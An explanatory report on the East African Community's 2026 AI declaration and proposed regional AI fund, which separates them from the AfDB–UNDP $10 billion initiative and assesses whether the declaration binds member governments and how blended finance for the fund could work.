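# The East African Community's AI declaration and regional AI fund, and the $10 billion African AI initiative

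## The two announcements and the bodies behind them

In early 2026, two groups of public bodies announced plans to fund artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. At the Nairobi AI Forum of 9–10 February, the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, a continent-wide programme through which they hope to raise up to $10 billion by 2035. On 1 April, ministers of the East African Community (EAC), an organisation of eight states, adopted the EAC Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda. Among other things, they called for a Regional AI Technologies Fund, which would pay for AI research in member states and help turn it into products.

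The Bank described the initiative as a partnership with UNDP and private partners, and did not list the EAC as a partner. News reports have confused the two plans, and at least one gives the wrong date for the Nairobi launch.

### How the dates and the money got mixed up

In a press release republished by eTrade for all as *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, the Bank traces its announcement to a panel at the February forum with representatives of Italy, Kenya, the European Union and UNDP. The release reached the press about two weeks later. Onyeagoro (2026) repeated most of it on 24 February in *AfDB and UNDP Launch $10 Billion Initiative to Drive AI Adoption*. Africa News Agency's *$10B AI Initiative set to unlock 40M jobs by 2035* dates the launch at the forum to 23 February, thirteen days after the forum ended. The agency seems to have mistaken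 the date of the publicity for the date of the event.

A post-event report on the website of the Italian embassy in Nairobi, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026), settles the date. Its compilers list the initiative among four announcements at the forum, and they label it a "Co-Design Launch", which suggests that the partners had still to work out much of the programme. (They also put the jobs target at 45 million, where the Bank has 40 million.)

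The confusion about money came after Kigali. The news site iAfrica wrote that the EAC declaration "comes alongside" the $10 billion initiative and treated the two as signs of a single shift towards large, coordinated investment. The same article also discusses a planned data centre in Uganda, which makes three projects with different backers look like one investment programme. iAfrica also covered the declaration and the initiative separately. In the combined article, it did attribute the $10 billion to the Bank and UNDP, but a quick reader could easily think that the money finances the regional fund or will go mainly to East Africa.

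The two plans are easy to confuse because both count on private investors and the regional fund has no stated size. *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development* (Benamara, 2026) describes each of the declaration's commitments but gives no amount for the fund. It also lists partners whose support the ministers acknowledged, and neither the Bank nor UNDP is among them. Kenya is the obvious link between the two events, since it belongs to the EAC and its government co-hosted the Nairobi forum with Italy and UNDP, but the connection is slight and does not direct any of the initiative's money to the fund.

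The East African Community's declaration is also distinct from an older one from Kigali. The first Global AI Summit on Africa, a meeting of over 1,000 officials, business people and academics, ended in Kigali in April 2025 with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which a wider group of countries backed. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* links to a report that African leaders were seeking a continental AI fund, so a search for "Kigali", "AI declaration" and "fund" can turn up the older text.

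### The organisations

The East African Community is an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Arusha, Tanzania. Its members, which it calls Partner States, are Kenya, Somalia and Tanzania on the Indian Ocean coast and, further west, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It aims to deepen political, economic and social cooperation among them. The East African Community's *Overview of EAC* lists a customs union, a common market dating from 2010 and a monetary union still in preparation, with a political federation as the long-term aim. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the first version in 1967, but it collapsed ten years later. The same three countries revived it under a treaty that took effect in July 2000. Somalia, the newest member, joined in March 2024.

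The East African Community's *Quick Facts about EAC* puts the population at 331.1 million in 2023 and the combined economy at $312.9 billion in 2021. The output figure is old, but the organisation was still using it in late 2025, in *The 25th Ordinary Summit* (2025). A regional fund of $10 billion would equal about 3 per cent of the eight economies' combined output in 2021, and nothing in Benamara's account of the declaration suggests a fund that large.

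The EAC's heads of state meet as the Summit. Below them, the Council of Ministers makes policy and assigns particular subjects to Sectoral Councils, made up of the ministers responsible for those subjects in their own governments. Specialised institutions do much of the technical work, and two of them are relevant here.

The East African Science and Technology Commission (EASTECO) coordinates the work of the Partner States and their national science bodies. The EAC's leaders agreed to create it in 2007, but it became fully operational only in 2015, with offices in Kigali, according to EASTECO's *Historical Background*. It has led the drafting of the EAC AI Strategy, the regional plan for 2026 to 2031. EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026) described the strategy as still unfinished on 5 May.

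The Inter-University Council for East Africa (IUCEA), headquartered in Kampala, is the EAC's higher education body. It is working with EASTECO and GIZ, the German government's development agency, to set up a network of universities for AI teaching and research.

The African Development Bank belongs to governments inside and outside Africa and finances projects across the continent through loans, guarantees and some investments in companies. Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* calls it a "regional multilateral development finance institution", where "regional" means all of Africa, not just East Africa.

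UNDP is the United Nations' main development agency, not a bank. Its country offices advise governments and run programmes, largely with donors' money. Jean-Luc Stalon, the head of its Kenya office, spoke for UNDP on the AI 10 Billion Initiative.

### The conference in Kigali

The EAC holds a Regional Science, Technology and Innovation Conference every two years. EASTECO and IUCEA jointly hosted the fourth at the Kigali Convention Centre from 30 March to 1 April 2026, as the Mount Kenya Times had announced the week before. It was the first edition to put AI at the centre of the programme, and its theme was "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa". More than 450 delegates from all eight Partner States took part, according to EAC Germany's *East African Community Takes a Defining Step Toward a Regional AI Network* (2026), a bulletin on German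 cooperation with the Community.

On the first day, the organisers launched the EAC AI Alliance, a German-backed scheme to bring governments, universities and companies under one regional framework. They also invited universities to apply to the alliance's research and teaching network. The conference included a Digital Leaders Forum, where senior officials worked on the draft EAC AI Strategy. Andrea Aguer Ariik Malueth, a deputy secretary general of the EAC, presented the alliance as a way to move beyond scattered national efforts.

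Many speakers worried about dependence. allAfrica's *Regional Collaboration Critical for Africa's AI Future* quotes the keynote speaker, Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information and communications technology (ICT), warning that East Africans could "remain consumers of AI systems built elsewhere". She proposed regional data centres and a joint fund for AI research and innovation, similar to the one in the declaration. Mahlet Teshome Kabede, a science policy officer at the African Union (AU), argued for common rules, saying that fragmented ones would keep investment away and that no single country could sustain the infrastructure alone. ITWeb Africa's *EAC moves to create unified "AI Sovereignty" bloc* quotes a European Union official, Barbara Barone, who also favoured acting together. Norman Schraepel of GIZ was more cautious. He told the delegates that "AI is not a technology fix"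 and emphasised skills.

Ministers adopted the declaration on the last day. Their portfolios were science, technology and innovation; ICT; education; and EAC affairs, meaning a government's dealings with the Community. Daniel (2026), in *East Africa agrees on 15 resolutions to advance AI*, counted fifteen resolutions. The text may have been open to additions until late in the proceedings, since the Science for Africa Foundation's *Open Research proposals adopted in East Africa's AI declaration* (2026) credits a side event at the conference with proposals that ended up in it.

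The ministers acknowledged help from the Rwandan government, Germany, the African Union Commission (the union's secretariat) and AUDA-NEPAD (its development agency). They also thanked UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which has used its AI readiness assessment in six of the eight Partner States. Benamara's list does not specify what each partner contributed, though Rwanda was the host country and Germany contributed through GIZ's work on the alliance. The ministers were acknowledging support for the conference and its preparation, which does not mean that these partners pledged money to the fund.

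### Models, training data and compute

The complaint that others build the systems and East Africans merely use them rests on three terms.

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, rather than from rules its makers write out. It starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which it uses to make guesses about the examples, such as the next word in a sentence. A training procedure measures the error in each guess and shifts the numbers slightly so that the model would do a little better on the same example next time. After a huge number of repetitions, the numbers capture patterns in the examples, and people can use the model on new material. Chatbots run on models of this kind, as do programs that look for disease in photographs of leaves.

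The examples are the training data. They can be text, recordings, images or records such as hospital files, and they largely determine what a model does well. A model trained on a lot of English and little Kiswahili will usually be worse in Kiswahili, and a leaf-disease model trained on another continent's crops may fail on a Ugandan farm. allAfrica quotes Caroline Asiimwe, who heads the East African Kiswahili Commission, as saying at the conference that AI "needs datasets from our languages". Collecting those datasets, checking them and getting permission to use them costs money before training starts.

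Compute means specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers need compute to train a model and then to run it each time somebody uses it. They often measure it in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

In Nairobi, the organisers also promised 130 African innovators 1.5 million GPU hours through the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. That averages about 11,500 hours each, or one chip running continuously for roughly sixteen months. This amount is useful for adapting an existing model or training a small one, but it is very far below what the leading companies use for a new general-purpose model. The hours also come from foreign suppliers, which is the sort of dependence Ingabire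 was worried about.

### Chronology, 2024 to November 2026

Sources differ on whether ministers had adopted the EAC AI Strategy by mid-November 2026. The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026) reported that a Sectoral Council adopted it at the end of October, whereas Whitehead (2026), in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, still described a draft before ministers on 17 November. The Observer gives the meeting's dates, venue and chair's name, so its account deserves more weight. The full Council of Ministers met later, and its 48th ordinary meeting had opened in Kampala by 24 November, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Participates in 48th Ordinary Meeting of EAC Council of Ministers* (2026). Akankwatsa (2026), in *EAC ministers move to strengthen law against cross-border trade barriers*, reported a decision on trade law on 30 November.

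- 2024: The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy.
- 4 April 2025: Leaders at the Global AI Summit on Africa issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali.
- June 2025: The African Development Bank published *Africa's AI Productivity Gain*, the report that guides its initiative.
- 9–10 February 2026: The Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at the Nairobi AI Forum.
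- 23–24 February 2026: News of the initiative spread through the African press.
- 30 March 2026: The EAC's science conference opened in Kigali with the launch of the EAC AI Alliance.
- 1 April 2026: EAC ministers adopted the Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and called for the regional fund.
- 5 May 2026: EASTECO and its partners were still finishing the EAC AI Strategy.
- 27–31 October 2026: The Sectoral Council responsible for education, science and technology met in Kampala and adopted the strategy.
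- 30 November 2026: The EAC Council of Ministers, at its 48th ordinary meeting, approved a bill against trade barriers for the regional parliament to consider.

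## What the Kigali declaration says and whether it binds governments

The Kigali declaration almost certainly does not bind the governments whose ministers adopted it. The ministers adopted it at a conference, and press summaries of their resolutions give no deadlines or sums of money. The EAC AI Strategy has a stronger legal basis, because a Sectoral Council reportedly adopted it in October 2026, and the EAC Treaty treats a Sectoral Council's decisions as binding. How much the strategy obliges a government to do depends on how specific it is.

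### The fifteen resolutions

The East African Business Council (2026), a regional business association, offers the declaration for download on its conference page. The two fullest press summaries are Benamara's and Agaba's (2026) *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*. Neither numbers the resolutions, but Benamara's summary divides fairly naturally into fifteen items, which matches Daniel's count. The table below follows that division. Its verbs are the reporters' and may differ from the ministers' wording. A dash means that Agaba does not list the item.

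| Group | Resolution | Verb in Benamara | Verb in Agaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Regional Centre of Excellence for Emerging Technologies | call for | propose |
| Institutions | EAC AI Alliance | agree to strengthen | agree to form |
| Institutions | Regional Digital Leaders Forum | propose | – |
| Money | Regional AI Technologies Fund | endorse | agree to establish |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing, data centres, cloud systems and innovation hubs | agree to invest | commit to invest |
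| Skills | Common curricula and certificates | commit to strengthen | agree to harmonise |
| Skills | Keeping skilled people in the region | commit | – |
| Skills | Closer work between universities and industry | call for | – |
| Data and regulation | National AI policies in line with the regional one | support | – |
| Data and regulation | AI as a priority of industrial policy | agree to elevate | – |
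| Data and regulation | Common rules on data | emphasise | – |
| Data and regulation | Ethical AI and regulation according to risk | commit to promote | – |
| Data and regulation | African AI sovereignty | commit to support | pledge to promote |
| Open science | Reform of research, its funding and its evaluation | commit | – |
| Partnerships | Regional and global cooperation on AI | agree to strengthen | – |

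Reporters used different verbs for the same resolution, so the choice between "endorse" and "commit" means little. Nkurunziza (2026) added a third version in *The EAC Multi-Million AI Fund*, writing that the member states had "launched" the regional fund. Endorsing a fund means agreeing that it is a good idea, establishing one means giving it a legal form and someone to run it, and launching one suggests that applicants can soon ask for money. Nkurunziza's article does not name a manager, an opening date or an amount, despite the "multi-million" in its title, so "endorsed" is the safest of the three verbs.

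The organisers launched the alliance two days before the ministers adopted anything, but Benamara calls it "proposed" and Agaba says ministers agreed to form it.

Neither summary gives a sum or a date for any of the fifteen items. The only amounts in Agaba's account of the conference are prizes, including $160,000 that EASTECO and its partners divided among sixteen young companies. The gap is most obvious for infrastructure, since data centres are probably the most expensive item on the list. Ministers agreed to invest in them, but the summaries do not mention any agreement on how much each state would pay or where to build them.

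Responsibility is nearly as vague. The centre of excellence would coordinate policy, infrastructure, research and skills, but neither Benamara nor Agaba names the institution that should set it up or the country that would host it. Sylvance Okoth, the head of EASTECO, explained the infrastructure commitment to the press, so his commission is likely to handle much of the follow-up. EASTECO can draft plans and organise meetings, but it cannot raise money from national treasuries.

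The resolution on research has the clearest origin. It came from a side event held by AUDA-NEPAD and the Science for Africa Foundation, a charity that funds and supports African scientists. The two were promoting a draft "Vision for Open Research in Africa", which aims for an African-led system by 2034 in which anyone can find and reuse research. Ministers then called for reform of AI research through open science, work across disciplines and the use of indigenous knowledge. The resolution sets no specific requirement, such as a date by which publicly funded researchers must publish their data.

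Benamara also reports that the ministers reaffirmed their alignment with the EAC AI Strategy and the EAC Digital Transformation Strategy. Both were still drafts on 1 April, so the ministers were promising to follow documents whose contents their governments had not yet agreed, which makes more sense in a political statement than in a binding one.

### Declarations, directives and decisions

A declaration is a public statement of what its makers believe or intend. A directive is an instruction, usually from the EAC's Council of Ministers to the Partner States or an EAC institution. A decision settles a particular matter, such as whether to approve a plan or a budget. In practice, directives and decisions overlap a good deal, and EAC officials count them together.

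The EAC Treaty determines which of these texts have legal force. Article 14 empowers the Council of Ministers to issue regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions. Under Article 16, the regulations, directives and decisions bind the Partner States, as well as the EAC's own institutions other than the Summit, the court and the regional parliament. Article 16 does not include recommendations or opinions, and neither article mentions declarations.

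Under Article 14 of the treaty, a Sectoral Council's decisions count as decisions of the full Council. A group of education and science ministers can therefore bind all eight governments, provided they are meeting as a Sectoral Council on a subject the full Council has given them.

Article 15 gives each government a chance to block an act before it becomes binding. The leader of any national delegation to the Council can record an objection to a proposal, and the Council must then stop and refer the proposal to the heads of state unless the delegation withdraws the objection.

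The fourth route is legislation. The Council adopts a bill, the East African Legislative Assembly debates and passes it, and the heads of state assent. The trade-barriers bill of 30 November has completed only the first step. InAfrika's *EAC ministers back trade-barrier bill for regional assembly* (2026) points out that ministers' approval did not itself abolish any of the charges that traders complain about. Likewise, if the Partner States want common AI rules that courts can apply directly to companies, they will probably need an act of this kind or national laws in all eight countries.

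The best argument that the Kigali declaration binds governments is that the people who adopted it included the ministers for EAC affairs, who sit on the Council. If they can bind their governments in Kampala in October, they could arguably do so in Kigali in April.

The treaty gives the power to bind governments to an organ of the Community, not to individual ministers. In January, the East African Community's *EASTECO and IUCEA to Host 4th Regional Science, Technology and Innovation Conference* (2026) described the event, then planned for 4–6 March, as a gathering of policymakers, researchers, business leaders, development partners and civil society. *EAC Leaders Convene for 4th Science, Technology and Innovation Conference in Kigali*, on the website of Kenya's ministry for EAC affairs, lists a "Ministerial Dialogue" among the sessions. By contrast, the October meeting in Kampala was the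 21st session of a Sectoral Council, and the November meeting was the 48th of the full Council. Nothing in the accounts of the Kigali conference suggests that the ministers met there as either body.

If the Council of Ministers had adopted the same fifteen points as a decision, Article 16 would apply, even if the text were still called a "declaration". The Council could still do this. It could also "take note" of the text, a common formula in international organisations, which would leave its status unchanged.

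East African ministers had produced a similar text before. In June 2024, ministers from the wider region adopted the Nairobi Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in Eastern Africa at a forum that UNESCO and the Kenyan government organised in Nairobi, according to GCED Clearinghouse, an online library of education documents. Many of the same ministerial portfolios were represented in Kigali.

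The usual alternative is a treaty, which is slow. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention, binds the states that ratify it. African leaders adopted it in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, according to *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region* by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A nine-year wait would have taken the EAC well past the end of its AI strategy.

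### What a government could be held to

The regional fund is a good test of whether the declaration binds governments. Suppose that by 2028 one Partner State has paid nothing into the fund and has no plans to, and that Kenya wants to complain.

Kenya could go to the East African Court of Justice in Arusha. Article 28 of the treaty lets a Partner State bring a case against another that has failed to fulfil a treaty obligation. Under Article 29, the EAC's secretary general can start a separate procedure, which begins with a letter to the government concerned and goes through the Council. Article 30 lets residents of a Partner State challenge the legality of a government's actions, usually within two months.

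All three would have trouble finding an obligation. The ministers did not adopt the declaration as the Council, so Article 16 does not make it binding. Even if a judge decided that the text was binding, it would still be unclear what the state had failed to do. The summaries do not give an amount, a due date or a formula for sharing the cost. They do not even establish that governments must contribute, since the ministers expected a mixture of public and private money. The state could also argue that it supports the fund and is waiting for it to be created.

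Kenya might argue more generally from Article 103 of the treaty, in which the Partner States undertake to cooperate in science and technology, including by jointly setting up and supporting research institutions. This is a legal duty, and a lawyer could cite the declaration as evidence of what the governments now think it requires. But the duty is too broad to oblige a government to pay a particular sum, and a government that takes part in EASTECO's work could reasonably claim to be meeting it already.

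Kenya has no case at the moment, but it would have one if the Council had decided that each Partner State must pay $2 million into the fund by 30 June 2028 (an invented figure). That obligation would be binding under Article 16 and specific enough for a judge to apply. The court could declare the non-payer in breach, and Article 38 would require that government to comply without delay. The heads of state could also act against it under Article 143, which covers states that default on financial and other obligations. None of this guarantees payment, because the court depends on governments to carry out its judgments.

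The Council or a Sectoral Council has to take a decision on the fund before it can reach that point. The Observer's report on the October session in Kampala covers AI at some length but mentions neither the fund nor the centre of excellence.

### How the AI strategy reached ministers

The EAC AI Strategy followed a more conventional process. In May 2026, EASTECO brought the draft to a validation workshop in Kampala. At such workshops, officials and specialists from the Partner States review a draft, request changes and confirm that it reflects what their countries want before ministers see it. This validation creates no obligations.

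ITWeb Africa's headline, *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*, is accurate in that technical sense, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the strategy was in force. The workshop aimed to build consensus on the strategy and on a framework for carrying it out, according to a concept note described by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. Okoth told the newspaper that the Partner States needed a "synchronised approach" to AI.

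EAC Germany describes the strategy as a practical document about how people use AI to produce food, diagnose patients, run businesses and deliver government services. Its drafters think these uses are too scattered and uneven to help most East Africans, and that governments can spread them by aligning their national efforts. Fortunate Muyambi, Okoth's deputy, told ITWeb Africa that a common framework is also meant to make AI development and governance responsible, inclusive and ethical. According to the article, member states would be able to review how organisations deploy AI.

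The drafters also had to align the strategy with several others. The concept note lists the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy and EAC Vision 2050, the organisation's long-term development plan. It also lists the EAC Digital Transformation Strategy, which covers all digital policy from 2026 to 2030 and was itself still a draft in May.

The Sectoral Council on Education, Science and Technology, Culture and Sports reportedly adopted the AI strategy in late October. According to The Observer, it also adopted the Digital Transformation Strategy and a biotechnology strategy. The newspaper expects the three strategies to guide work in education, agriculture, healthcare, industry and public administration, but gives no budget for any of them.

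If that report is right, then under the treaty the AI strategy became a Council decision at the end of October. Yet on 17 November Whitehead described it as a draft still before ministers. Whitehead may have used older material, since iAfrica's item is very short and doesn't give the date ministers received the draft. Or the ministers may have been a different group. The October session covered education and science, and Uganda's minister of state for primary education chaired it. Another Sectoral Council handles the EAC's communications policy, and its members might well expect a say on an AI strategy.

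The most likely explanation is that the full Council was about to meet, and it normally reviews the Sectoral Councils' work. Channel Africa's *EAC officials meet in Uganda to boost regional trade* (2026) reports that senior officials began preparing for the 48th meeting on 23 November, six days after Whitehead's article, with the permanent secretaries to follow on 27 and 28 November. On this reading, one group of ministers had adopted the strategy and a more senior group was about to consider it, which would make "before ministers" imprecise but not quite wrong.

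What happened next is less clear. Channel Africa listed digital growth among the subjects for the Council, while allAfrica described an agenda of past decisions, finance, administration and regional integration. InAfrika's report on the ministers' session of 30 November covers the trade-barriers bill and a social security framework for people who work in more than one member country. It does not mention AI, but it links to an account by Uganda's ministry for EAC affairs, and the link text refers to a broad policy package on trade, mobility and "digital". The Council may therefore have dealt with the Digital Transformation Strategy, and perhaps the AI strategy too, but this is a guess based on that one word.

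For most practical purposes, the uncertainty is minor. The treaty does not require the full Council to adopt a Sectoral Council's decision a second time. A government could use the Council meeting to reopen the strategy, but there is no report of one trying.

A bigger limitation is that a binding decision can require very little. In October the same ministers approved an introductory AI course for universities and, in The Observer's words, directed Partner States "to consider integrating" it into degree programmes. Article 16 applies because this is a directive, but a government can comply by considering the course and deciding against it. Much of the AI strategy may work the same way. Adopting it commits the Partner States to a shared plan, but unless the implementation framework sets specific tasks and dates, nobody will be able to show that a particular government has broken that commitment.

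### Delivery and the case for non-binding texts

At the end of the Kigali conference, South Sudan's ICT minister, Ateny Wek Ateny, warned his colleagues that the discussions would be meaningless without concrete action. "The real measure of progress lies not in declarations, but in delivery," he said, according to Nkurunziza. Usta Kaitesi, Rwanda's minister of state for foreign affairs, was more positive about the fund but called it only a starting point.

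Channel Africa reports that the EAC's Council issued 3,697 decisions and directives from its first meeting to its 47th. According to the EAC's own review, governments and EAC institutions have fully carried out 2,587 of them (70 per cent), started but not finished 838, and done nothing on 272. The review counts a request for a report the same as a customs reform, which is much harder to complete. The chance that they will carry out an expensive commitment, such as a shared data centre, is therefore probably below 70 per cent.

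In the *Joint Communique of the EAC Secretary General Convening 2026* (2026), participants at the meeting expressed concern about "persistent default on Treaty obligations" by some Partner States. They also complained that the EAC had postponed some of the heads of state's directives and new institutions from 2024 to 2031. A delay that long would take up the AI strategy's entire term, which ends in 2031.

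A binding Council directive requires universities to charge students from other Partner States on the same terms as local students and to accept fees in local currency. At the October session in Kampala, ministers found that some universities had not fully complied. They recommended a regional study of the problem, with results due two sessions later, and it seems nobody proposed going to court. If this is how the EAC treats a clear and binding directive, the legal gap between the declaration and a Council decision is smaller in practice than it appears in the treaty.

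If enforcement is weak anyway, governments lose less by choosing a non-binding declaration, and they can agree faster and on more subjects. Ministers from several portfolios could agree on fifteen subjects at a three-day conference because none of them was spending money or giving up powers. If each resolution had been binding, finance ministries and attorneys general would have wanted to examine it, and the list might have been shorter or taken much longer to agree.

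A declaration can still change what officials do. Ateny said his ministry would work with South Sudan's ministries of higher education and EAC affairs on the Kigali goals, Daniel reported. Civil servants in Juba can now cite the declaration when they want the three ministries to meet. Donors can cite it too. The German government was already paying for work on the AI alliance, and a text backed by eight governments helps such a donor show that it is following a regional plan rather than inventing one. The day after the conference, the Science for Africa Foundation published a statement presenting the research resolution as a boost for its own campaign.

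The university network gives this argument some support. The organisers launched it in Kigali at the end of March, and the Sectoral Council formally approved it seven months later, so a political announcement became a decision fairly quickly. But the declaration probably deserves little credit for this, because the network already had German backing and a launch date when the ministers adopted their text.

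Ahmed Farah, the executive director of the East African Business Council, told the Digital Leaders Forum in Kigali that an AI project can attract finance only if it solves a measurable problem, has "a paying customer or committed budget", operates under predictable rules and can grow across several markets. The declaration helps a little with the last two conditions, because it shows companies that eight governments intend to make their rules more alike, but it does not help with the budget. Coordination by declaration tends to work when everyone wants roughly the same thing and joining costs little, as with open research or a university network. The regional fund and the shared data centres need someone to pay for them, and finance ministries will want to know how much.

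## The Regional AI Technologies Fund and who would pay for it

In early December 2026, the Regional AI Technologies Fund was still a plan. Ministers had agreed on what it should do and what kind of money it should use, but no report on the fund names anyone who has paid into it. The plan relies on public money to absorb early losses, and several Partner States already fail to pay their ordinary dues to the EAC. A small fund would still be affordable, especially if donors or the governments that pay their dues were willing to start it.

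### What ministers agreed

Ministers want the fund to pay for research and help turn it into products. iAfrica emphasises the products, reporting that ministers see the lack of steady finance for taking AI ideas "from pilot to market" as one of the biggest gaps in African technology. The fund would help teams move beyond a pilot, which is a small trial, often paid for by a grant. For example, a team might show in one Ugandan district that its program can recognise cassava disease, but then find nobody to pay for the staff and compute it needs to offer the service in five countries.

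Monica Musenero, Uganda's science minister, expected something broader. Nkurunziza reports her as saying that the fund would help hold down the cost of access to AI tools. This differs from investing in companies, because the fund may get its money back if it buys a share in a company, but not if it pays a university's computing bill. A fund can do both, though private investors will only be interested in buying shares.

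The press accounts omit the fund's size, manager, opening date, contribution formula, host country and eligibility rules. Governments will find it hard to settle these separately, because a finance ministry cannot budget for its share until it knows the total and the formula, and a private investor will want to know who will manage the fund before discussing an amount.

The rule on who may apply could cause the most argument. Kenya has many more technology companies than Burundi or Somalia, so a fund that picked only the most promising applications would probably spend a lot of its money in Nairobi. Other governments might ask why they should contribute. Reserving a share for each country would make those governments more willing to pay, but the manager would have to turn down some stronger projects, and investors might expect lower returns.

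Only Nkurunziza describes the fund as already "launched". The photographs with the article may have added to the confusion, since they show young entrepreneurs holding oversized cheques. Those cheques were for EASTECO's separate prizes of $10,000 each, which iAfrica says came from COYWA, a programme for companies led by women or young people. The winners also received mentoring and help with setting up their businesses. COYWA is a grant scheme that was already running when ministers adopted the declaration, though it could be a model for part of the regional fund.

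The EAC's budget also suggests that the fund has not started. The East African Legislative Assembly's *EALA Receives EAC Budget Estimates for 2026/2027 Financial Year for Scrutiny* (2026) lists what each EAC institution would receive in the year from July 2026, and the fund is not on the list. The nine amounts add up to $109.0 million of the $110.9 million total, which leaves about $1.9 million unexplained. The Secretariat could have set aside start-up money within its own $59.7 million, but a sizeable fund would probably be visible in these figures.

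The documents therefore support only the claim that there is an agreement to create the fund. A stronger claim would be justified if the Council of Ministers approved the fund's rules or a contributor announced a payment.

### How blended finance works

Blended finance combines public or charitable money with private money in one fund or project. The public contributors accept more risk or a lower return so that private investors will join a venture they would otherwise avoid.

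Suppose the EAC creates a $100 million fund. (All figures here are invented.) Governments and donors give $20 million in grants, a development bank lends $30 million, and private investors put in $50 million. The fund's manager spends all of it on young AI companies and a small data centre.

The contributors agree in advance on the order in which they will bear losses. Losses come out of the grants first, so the grants are called the "first-loss" layer. If losses exceed the grants, the development bank bears the next part, and private investors lose money only after the bank's loan is also gone.

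Some of the companies then fail, and the fund loses $30 million. The first $20 million uses up the grants, and the bank loses the other $10 million. Private investors lose nothing. If the contributors had shared losses in proportion to what they put in, private investors would have lost $15 million, because they supplied half of the money.

The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger loss, in millions of dollars.

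| Total loss | Grants lose | Development bank loses | Private investors lose | Private loss without layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

In each row, the layers change who bears the loss but not its total, and they do not make the companies any safer. Even with $50 million absorbing losses before their own money does, private investors lose $10 million in the worst case, so they will still ask whether the fund has chosen good projects.

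Profits are usually paid out in the opposite order. The fund first pays private investors and the bank what it owes them. The governments and donors receive whatever is left, if anything. They accept these terms because they also want results that investors do not pay for, such as jobs or better farm advice.

There are two common objections to this arrangement. The first is that the public may be paying for protection that investors did not need. If a company could have raised money anyway, a first-loss grant only makes its investors richer. The second is that investors and managers have less reason to be careful when somebody else takes the first losses. Fund designers often address this by requiring the manager to invest some money too, or by delaying part of the manager's fee until the results are known. The reports on the Kigali declaration do not indicate whether the regional fund would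 have such rules.

People often judge a blended fund by how much private money each public dollar brings in, but the result depends heavily on what they count. The invented fund has $50 million of private money and $50 million from public bodies, so each public dollar brings in one private dollar. If only the grants count as public money, each grant dollar brings in $2.50 of private money. If the development bank's loan also counts as money that the grants attracted, each grant dollar brings in $4.

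Actual ratios of private to public money in poor countries have been low. Samantha Attridge and Lars Engen of ODI, a British think tank, estimated in *Blended Finance in the Poorest Countries* (2019) that each dollar from development banks and similar institutions brought in about 75 cents of private money across the developing world, but about 37 cents in low-income countries. At that rate, $50 million of public money would attract $18.5 million from private investors, and the fund would need about $135 million of public money to reach its $50 million private target.

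The estimate is several years old and is not specific to AI. Kenya and Tanzania are also richer than the countries the lower figure is based on, so a fund that worked mainly there might attract more private money. But Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan are all low-income countries, and a young AI company is probably a riskier investment than the power stations and banks that development lenders usually finance. The EAC would be sensible to plan on less than one private dollar for each public one.

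### Which projects could attract private money

Blended finance suits some of the fund's purposes better than others. A development bank expects repayment with interest, so its loans suit a project with regular income, such as a data centre that rents out compute. Private investors will buy shares if they think they can sell them later at a profit. Basic research offers neither kind of return. If ministers want the fund to pay for it, they will need grants for the research itself, in addition to the grants that protect investors.

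Investors call a project "bankable" if it can attract commercial finance. Ahmed Farah of the East African Business Council set out four conditions in Kigali that are a useful test of this: a measurable problem, a paying customer or committed budget, predictable rules, and room to grow across several markets.

Farah's examples were water losses, delays at ports and crops that spoil after harvest. To reduce port delays, a program could predict when ships will arrive and schedule trucks to meet them. A port authority can measure the hours the program saves, so the first condition is easy to meet. The port may also pay for the program, since idle trucks and ships cost its users money. Common rules on customs data would help with the third condition, and the same program might work in both Mombasa and Dar es Salaam.

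A set of recordings for training AI models in Kiswahili would do worse on this test, although ministers want more data in African languages. Many companies might use the recordings, but each would prefer that somebody else paid to collect them, and recordings in a small language such as Kirundi would attract even fewer buyers. Such recordings could be very useful to the public and still fail Farah's second condition, so a grant is the better way to pay for them.

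Governments can help meet that condition by becoming customers. Farah called for "anchor demand", meaning purchases by a large buyer that are certain enough to justify the investment. If several health ministries agreed to buy the same program for reading chest X-rays, its developer could show the contracts to a bank. Farah also wanted buyers in different countries to combine their orders, because many national markets are too small on their own.

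This would let governments support AI companies without first putting large sums into a fund. The governments would still have to pay their bills, and a supplier would look at a government's payment record before relying on its contract.

### The EAC's budget and unpaid contributions

The Partner States have a poor record of paying the EAC. They are supposed to provide more than half of its budget, and donors provide most of the rest. The East African Legislative Assembly reported a proposed 2026/27 budget of $110.9 million, with $62.8 million from Partner States, $46.1 million from donors, and about $2 million from reserves and other income. The Assembly's *EAC Secretary General Presents Budget Policy Statement to EALA General-Purpose Committee* (2026) gives $64.8 million for the Partner States, but that figure seems to include the reserves and other income.

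EASTECO was to receive $2.7 million and IUCEA $9.3 million. The invented fund's first-loss grants, at $20 million, would be more than seven times EASTECO's amount.

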